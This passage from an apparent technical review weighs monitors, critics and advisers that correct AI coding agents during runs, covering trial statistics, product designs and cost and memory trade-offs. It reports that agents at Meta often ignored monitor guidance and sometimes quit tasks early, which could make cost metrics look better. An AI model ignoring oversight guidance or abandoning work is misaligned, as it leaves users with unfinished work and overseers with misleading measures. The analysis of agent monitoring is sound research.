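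The published p-value for this difference, about 0.00003, was calculated as if all 8,032 checks were independent. But the checks came from only 1,470 runs, and each covered the whole trajectory so far, so one early mistake could lead to several flags. If every check on a run gave the same verdict, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero. The real uncertainty lies between these two extremes.

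### The split trial

Stronger evidence comes from a 15-day trial in which Meta turned Wink on for half of its live traffic and off for the other half. Nanda and colleagues report only the changes and their p-values, so the intervals below were calculated from these, assuming two-sided tests and roughly normal estimates.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
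| Tool-call failure rate | −4.2% | 0.0096 | −7.4% to −1.0% |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 | −8.8% to −1.8% |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 | −7.6% to −0.8% |
| Agent running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 | −9.0% to +0.4% |

These changes are relative. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about one fewer failure in every 450 calls. The first three effects are probably real, but each could be anywhere from about 1 or 2% to 7 or 8%.

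The averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the effect on the others was probably larger. If the entire token saving came from 29% of sessions, and these normally used as many tokens as the rest, the saving in them would be about 18%. The paper does not state whether the token count includes the tokens used by the monitor, which affect the total cost.

The trial did not measure whether the agent's code worked or whether developers kept it, so its results cannot be used to estimate r and d. The measures it did use could improve even when a session goes badly, because an agent that gives up early uses fewer tokens and a developer who abandons a session stops intervening in it. When the researchers sorted a sample of failed recoveries by hand, they found that the agent had ended the task prematurely in 22% of them.

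Recoveries failed most often because the agent ignored the guidance (37% of failures). Among successful recoveries, 39% were escapes from loops, 26% followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan, 17% followed advice not to overdo the work, and 17% followed a message with the right tool arguments.

Nanda and colleagues also report that Wink's guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered. Any background check carries this risk, because a loop that begins just after one check goes unnoticed until the next, and the agent keeps working while the monitor reads. Corrections for specification drift could also lead the agent to stop and ask the developer for input. The researchers consider those corrections justified but the extra turns undesirable. Engineer interventions still fell overall, though the paper doesn't specify whether answering the agent's question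 counts as one.

### Products in which the agent asks for help

Anthropic, GitHub and Cognition have each built a way for an agent to consult a second model while it works. In all three, the agent normally decides when to ask, so getting help depends on the agent recognizing that it needs it.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model that carries out the task and consults Opus when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make. Opus automatically receives the full conversation, so the cheaper model does not have to explain its problem.

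Anthropic's own tests suggest that agents are poor judges of when to ask for advice. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, agents tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks unless their instructions tell them when. Anthropic tried a short reminder for agents that had not consulted the adviser before their second turn. The reminder raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by about 7 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on the mid-sized Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus. On tasks where the agent would normally have first asked at turn 7 or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that an agent that asks before reading the problem gives the adviser little information and may skip a better-timed consultation later.

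A stricter prompt that required Haiku to consult the adviser before its first edit raised the pass rate by about 7.5 points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a web-research benchmark. All these figures are Anthropic's own claims, published without confidence intervals, but the company has little reason to invent results that show its product doing harm. The results suggest that no single rule for when to consult the adviser suits every task.

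The headline performance claims are harder to assess. The podcast SuperDataScience reports Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp, a difficult web-research benchmark, on which Haiku scored about 20% alone and 41% with Opus as its adviser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, has no setting to force or limit consultations. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* advises users to state such preferences in their instructions.

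GitHub's version, Rubber Duck, is a critic in the command-line edition of its Copilot agent. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic always runs on a different model from the agent so that it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. Copilot is instructed to consult it after planning a substantial change, partway through complex work, after writing tests, and when failures repeat. The agent can skip the critique if it judges a change too small to need one, but the user can request one at any time. The critic can read the code but cannot edit it. At first, a GPT model reviewed Claude's work, and GitHub (2026) later added a Claude critic for GPT agents.

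GitHub claims that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The announcement does not give the two models' scores, so the gain could be large or small. On problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, GitHub reports a gain of 3.8%. The announcement includes no test of a critic from the agent's own model family, so the figures do not show whether using a different family matters.

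Cognition's experience is the most relevant to small models because its first attempt failed. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a "smart friend" tool that let the company's fast SWE-1.5 model consult Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-1.5 was not good enough at choosing when to consult it or what to include in the query. A stronger successor did better, though still not well enough for Cognition, while pairs of frontier models worked well. Yan gives no success rates. He suggests requiring at least one consultation per task, or setting fixed rules for known difficulties such as merge conflicts (incompatible edits to the same code).

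When the agent had not opened an important file, the adviser tended to invent a theory about it. Cognition found it better for the adviser to tell the agent to read the file and ask again.

### Products that intervene unasked

Cognition also runs a reviewer, Devin Review, that automatically examines the code the company's agent, Devin, proposes to add to a project. The reviewer and Devin respond to each other repeatedly before a person looks at the code. Yan claims that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposal and that about 58% of those bugs are severe. He doesn't give a false alarm rate.

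He reports that the review works best when the reviewer starts without the agent's history. The reviewer then has less text to read and can question assumptions that the agent has accepted. This fits the finding from *Self-Correction Bench* that models correct errors more readily when the errors appear to be someone else's. But the reviewer sees only finished code, so it cannot help an agent that gets stuck before producing any.

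In *Decision-Time Guidance*, Li, Kumar and colleagues describe a lightweight classifier that triggers short instructions to Replit's coding agent at crucial moments in its work. ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages, recent tool results and error patterns, then picks which guidance, if any, to add before the next step. Replit had found that adding more reminders made the agent worse at following instructions, because the reminders competed with one another and with the user's messages.

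*Guardian*, a monitor for groups of agents, checks each active agent every 60 seconds for loops, missed steps and drift, then either keeps watching or sends guidance. For a slow local model, checking after a set number of steps would be better, because the model might not finish even one step in a minute.

Cognition has since moved some of the judgment away from the cheaper model. Cognition says its newer system, Devin Fusion, uses frontier models for planning and review and cheaper ones to carry out the work. None of these companies has published a direct comparison between an agent that asks for help and the same agent with a monitor that interrupts it.

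### What carries over to a small deployment

Meta could detect changes of 4 or 5% because it had so much traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change in tool-call failures, a deployer would need about 160,000 tool calls in each half of a trial, even if every call were independent. Someone with one local agent can only hope to detect much larger effects.

Wink's main engineering advantage, that its checks do not delay the agent, may also disappear on a small device. Wink's monitor runs on separate computing capacity. If the monitor and the agent shared one graphics processor, background checks would slow the agent down.

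How well the guidance would work is also uncertain. The agents at Meta ignored some of it, even though they included frontier models, and the trial does not show how a small agent would respond.

The evidence on asking for help is more useful to someone with a small agent, because results from two companies agree. Haiku benefited from a reminder, which larger models did not need, and SWE-1.5 could not tell when it needed help. A deployer with access to a hosted adviser should therefore use ordinary software to trigger consultations, for example when the same call has failed twice or the agent is about to finish. Anthropic's tool accepts only Claude models as the working agent, so a local agent would need its own connection to a hosted model.

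Without a connection, the deployer can still copy the simplest part of Wink. More than half of the sampled recoveries involved loops or wrong tool arguments. Code that counts repeated calls and checks arguments against each tool's specification can catch many of these problems without a second model.

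## What each form of correction costs

A monitor uses extra resources on every run, including runs that would have succeeded without it. Some forms of correction cost money, while others use memory or time on the deployer's own machine. The same resources could go to a second full attempt or a larger agent, so the comparison should include those options too.

Khan and Khan timed their two monitors, and Liu and colleagues recorded the price and delay of LivePlan's rules and adviser. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory use of a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The table combines these figures with estimates, such as the memory for a 4-billion-parameter critic.

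| Option | Extra computation | Delay | Extra memory | Access to the agent's weights | Labelled data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | At least one more call per review | The agent's own writing time | Longer context | No | None | No |
| Fixed rules | Almost none | Milliseconds | Almost none | No | None | No |
| Probe | None measured | None measured | About 10 kilobytes | Yes, to read activations | 35 steps in the study | No |
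| Second call to the same model | One short call per check | 10–12% of running time | A second, shorter context | No | None | No |
| Small trained critic | One small-model call per check | Depends on the hardware | 2 GB (0.6 billion) to over 8 GB (4 billion) | No | Hundreds of tasks or thousands of steps | No |
| Hosted stronger adviser | $0.01–$0.06 per task | About 6–40 seconds | None locally | No | None | Yes |
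| Second full attempt | Up to 100% | Up to double | None if run in turn | No | None, but needs a way to choose | No |
| Larger agent | More at every step | Longer steps on the same hardware | The additional weights | No | None | No, if local |

The second call is the closest measured equivalent to self-review, but self-review could cost more because an agent that reviews its work in its own context has to process a longer history.

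### What the headline figures leave out

Khan and Khan's 10–12% is the monitor's share of total running time, so the monitor adds 11–14% to the agent's own time. The figure depends on how much the agent writes. Their agent wrote out its reasoning at every step, while the monitor wrote at most 80 tokens per check. If an agent's steps are mostly short tool calls, the same checks will take up a larger share of the total running time.

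The figure of zero for the probe covers running it but not building it. Reaching Khan and Khan's target of 200 examples of each class would take about 700 labelled steps at the rate of degraded steps in their better collection, and about 2,100 at the rate in the other. At eight steps per run, this is roughly 90 to 270 runs. The deployer would have to repeat this work for each new agent, because a probe is trained on one model's activations.

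Training a critic takes more data. Wang and colleagues collected 11 runs on each of 350 training tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then replayed the agent's commands and tested its unfinished edits to label partial progress. Those 3,850 runs would cost about $150 to $1,800 at the $0.04 to $0.46 per unaided run that Liu and colleagues paid on the same benchmark. The critic worked on three other agents without retraining, but setting the alarm threshold required some scored runs from each agent.

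In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on advice that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 500 tasks. Using Opus itself to advise Qwen3-32B added $0.23 to the total cost per task, so similar advice for 500 tasks might cost about $115. In a second stage of training, the small critic wrote ten critiques at a time, and a judge model picked the best and the worst.

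Monitoring can also raise the cost of running the agent itself. Advice stays in the agent's context, so a 200-token message at step 10 of a 50-step run adds about 8,000 input tokens over the remaining steps. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces this cost but does not remove it. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that adding an adviser increased the steps per run and the input tokens per call. Waiting for advice mattered little there because running code and training models took far longer.

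Correction can also reduce the agent's costs. Gandhi and colleagues' critic helped GPT-OSS-20B finish in fewer steps, which cut the total cost per task from $0.07 to $0.03. The 5.3% token saving that Nanda and colleagues found at Meta may be another example.

Relative slowdowns can mislead when the unmonitored runs are very short. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, reports that a rule-based monitor made runs about 12 times longer, but the unmonitored runs averaged only 10 microseconds, far too short to include a call to a language model. The monitor added about 100 microseconds per run, which would not noticeably slow an agent that takes minutes.

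### Cost per solved task

The cost per solved task is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failed runs. These are the results for LivePlan on SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent | Cost per run, alone → LivePlan | Success rate, alone → LivePlan | Cost per solved task, alone → LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.05 → $0.15 | 21.8% → 34.1% | $0.23 → $0.44 |
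| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.78 → $1.04 | 13.2% → 28.4% | $5.92 → $3.66 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $0.24 → $0.24 | 52.5% → 58.0% | $0.46 → $0.41 |

The cost per solved task falls when the success rate grows by a larger factor than the cost per run. DeepSeek's success rate grew by a factor of 1.6, but its cost per run tripled, so each solved task cost more. The adviser added four cents per run, which nearly doubled the cost because DeepSeek's unaided runs were so cheap. LivePlan also discouraged DeepSeek from skipping work such as testing, so the average run grew from 16 steps to 30 and the agent's own cost rose by about eight cents.

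For Gemini, the adviser added only six cents to an expensive run, and the success rate more than doubled. LivePlan shortened Gemini's runs from 75 steps to 47, but the agent's own cost rose from $0.78 to $0.98, so each step cost about twice as much. Liu and colleagues do not explain the increase. One possible reason is that the deployer pays for proposed actions that LivePlan blocks, even if they do not count as steps. Because each run cost more, Gemini's lower cost per solved task comes entirely from its higher success rate.

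MiniMax solved more tasks with LivePlan at almost no extra cost, because it took the same number of steps as it did without LivePlan and its adviser cost only about a cent.

The average added cost given in the abstract is $0.08 per task, but LivePlan's effect on the cost of a run ranged from an increase of $0.26 to a saving of $0.05 across both benchmarks.

A deployer deciding whether to add a monitor should use the cost of each additional solved task, because the average cost per solved task also includes tasks the agent would have solved anyway. A monitor can be worth adding even if it raises that average. DeepSeek's additional fixes cost about $0.81 each, which is worthwhile for anyone who values a fix at more than that. Gemini's cost about $1.71 each, even though its average cost fell.

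The extra cost of full LivePlan over advice every five steps depends on the model. For Gemini, advice every five steps raised the success rate to 26.1% at $0.84 per run, or $3.21 per solved task, which is less than with full LivePlan. Switching to full LivePlan adds $0.20 per run and raises the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, so each additional solved task costs about $8.80. The same switch costs about $0.57 per additional solved task for DeepSeek and saves money for MiniMax.

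Switching to a different agent can be better than correcting the current one. MiniMax working alone solved 52.5% of the tasks, far more than either of the other agents solved with LivePlan. It cost $0.24 per run, which is nine cents more than DeepSeek with LivePlan and much less than Gemini even without LivePlan.

### A monitor or a second attempt

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent twice and choosing the better result when a monitor's disruption rate exceeds its recovery rate. In their HotPotQA results, always choosing the better of two attempts gained 6.7 to 11.0 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 for perfect intervention. But the second attempt doubles the computation, and the gain depends on how well the deployer can choose.

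Let c be the share of tasks on which one attempt succeeds and the other fails, and let a be the chance of choosing the successful one. The expected gain over a single attempt is then

$$\Delta = c\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Choosing at random produces no gain. The published gains imply that c was about 22% for Qwen and MiniMax and 13% for GLM. To match perfect intervention, the choice would have to be right about 85% of the time for Qwen and GLM, and 68% for MiniMax.

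Vasudev and colleagues also used their critic to choose between attempts at a task. It picked the successful attempt on seven of 11 tasks for GLM and two of eight for Qwen. As a result, GLM's success rate rose by 1.5 points and Qwen's fell by 2.6. These samples are too small to show whether the critic can choose well, but the results are no reason to assume it can.

A better chooser may need a lot of memory. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 30-billion-parameter chooser for coding agents. The chooser uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, which saves computation, but all the weights still take about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each.

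With a reliable test, an agent needs a second attempt only if the first fails, and nothing has to choose between the two. *FC-SWE* (2026) measured this for a coding agent, using the benchmark's own verification after each attempt. Allowing a second attempt raised the share of tasks solved from 27.9% to 36.3% and the tokens used per task from 2.36 million to 4.06 million.

In these results, tokens per solved task rose from 8.5 million with one attempt to 11.2 million with up to two and 23.7 million with up to 11, because the remaining tasks were harder. The figure would have stayed the same if every attempt had the same chance of success on every task. Training the agent was a better use of tokens. After reinforcement learning with a standard method, it solved 38.9% of tasks on the first attempt with 1.96 million tokens, not counting training.

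Liu and colleagues ran each agent twice unaided, so LivePlan can be compared with a second attempt at the same tasks. Assuming there were 264 tasks, their counts give the number solved in at least one of the two runs.

| Agent | LivePlan | Perfect choice between two unaided attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1% for $0.15 | 32.6% for $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% for $1.04 | 26.5% for $1.56 |
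| MiniMax-M2.5 | 58.0% for $0.24 | 58.3% for $0.48 |

LivePlan did about as well as choosing perfectly among attempts, without needing to know which attempt had succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues' recommendation to prefer a second attempt therefore applies better to monitors that only raise an alarm than to monitors that pass on specific advice from a stronger model. For DeepSeek, a second attempt would still be cheaper if the deployer had a good test of whether an attempt had succeeded.

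A middle course is to abandon a run that looks likely to fail and start again. Wang and colleagues allowed their critic to stop about 25% of runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the abandoned run's code edits raised it to 71.8%.

At a stricter setting of 10%, this method raised three agents' success rates by 3.0 to 4.0 points but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens. Success rates rose by less than 10% in relative terms, so all three agents used more tokens per solved task.

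Any new attempt also has to start without the effects of the previous one. This is possible if the agent can work on a fresh copy of the calendar program, but not if it has already sent an email.

### Two models on one device

The studies behind these figures report no measurements on phones or on a single consumer graphics card shared by an agent and a monitor. Khan and Khan do not say what hardware they used or how much memory their monitors needed. A deployer therefore has to estimate memory use, starting with the weights. Many local models use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory but can reduce quality.

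| Models in memory | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| The same agent and a 0.6-billion critic | 9.2 GB | 2.3 GB |
| The same agent and a 4-billion critic | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Agent with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |

A model needs memory for its context as well as its weights. Wang and colleagues' critic used about 2 gigabytes including its context, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for its weights alone at 16 bits. An agent's context can take much more, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. For example, a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, needs about 4.7 gigabytes for a history of 32,000 tokens.

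Checking with a second call to the same model avoids loading a second set of weights, but the check still needs its own context. If the device has no room for both contexts, the software has to discard the stored results of processing the agent's history to run the check. The agent then has to process its whole history again before its next step. On a slow device, this reprocessing could take longer than the check itself.

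Wang and colleagues estimate that stopping runs that were going to fail saved 14.5% to 20.3% of the energy used by three local agents, after subtracting the energy the critic used. Those agents had 9 to 31 billion parameters, so the critic was at most 7% of the agent's size. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, the critic would be 15% of the agent's size, and its energy use would offset more of the saving.

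### A 4-billion-parameter agent working offline

Suppose an offline agent takes five minutes per run and solves 40% of its tasks, which works out to 12.5 minutes per solved task. If a second call to the same model adds 12% to the running time, the success rate would have to rise to about 45% to keep the time per solved task the same. The Cognitive Companion results give little reason to expect that gain, since a monitor using the agent's own model had almost no average effect on quality.

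Fixed rules are a better place to start because they use almost no time or memory. Even a limit on the number of steps can save computation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a rule based only on run length saved 11.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens, compared with 20.4% for the trained critic, with each allowed to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The deployer can set the step limit from a log of earlier runs whose results are known.

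If the device can test the result, as it can with the calendar program, retrying once after a failure is a reasonable next step. With a 60% failure rate, the average task would take eight minutes instead of five, and the device would need no extra weights. Without a test, the owner would have to compare the two results by hand.

A probe is possible if the software that runs the model gives access to its activations. The 90 to 270 labelling runs would take between 7 and 23 hours at five minutes each.

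A device with several gigabytes to spare could hold a 4-billion-parameter critic or an agent twice the size. The owner can try both on their own tasks before choosing. Running 50 tasks with each option would take about eight hours in total if each run still took five minutes, though both options would probably be slower.

### A fixed model reached through an API

A deployer who uses the agent through a provider's API normally can't use a probe, but memory is no longer a constraint. The deployer can run fixed rules at no charge and send the trajectory to a hosted adviser when a rule detects trouble.

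If someone has to use Gemini 2.5 Flash and values each fixed bug at $5, the rates measured on SWE-bench Pro imply that LivePlan would add fixes worth $0.76 per task at a cost of $0.26, a net gain of $0.50. Advice every five steps would add $0.65 for $0.06, a net gain of $0.59. LivePlan would be the better choice on these figures if each fix were worth more than about $8.80, although the two success rates are close. For someone who cares more about protecting runs that already succeed, LivePlan is the better choice whatever a fix is worth to them, because it spoiled far fewer of those runs.

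These sums only apply to work that the agent fails about as often as it failed the benchmark.

A deployer with a machine that has about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory can also run a small critic that reads only the agent's text. Wang and colleagues' critic worked on Gemini 3 Flash without access to its activations. A saving of 15% to 20% would be worth 11 to 16 cents on a $0.78 run but only about a cent on a DeepSeek run. In return, the deployer would lose about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

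The pilot that Vasudev and colleagues recommend would cost about $10 with DeepSeek and $91 with Gemini for 50 tasks, each run with and without LivePlan. At a net gain of $0.50 per task, the Gemini pilot would pay for itself after about 180 tasks, so it makes little sense for someone with only a few dozen bugs to fix.
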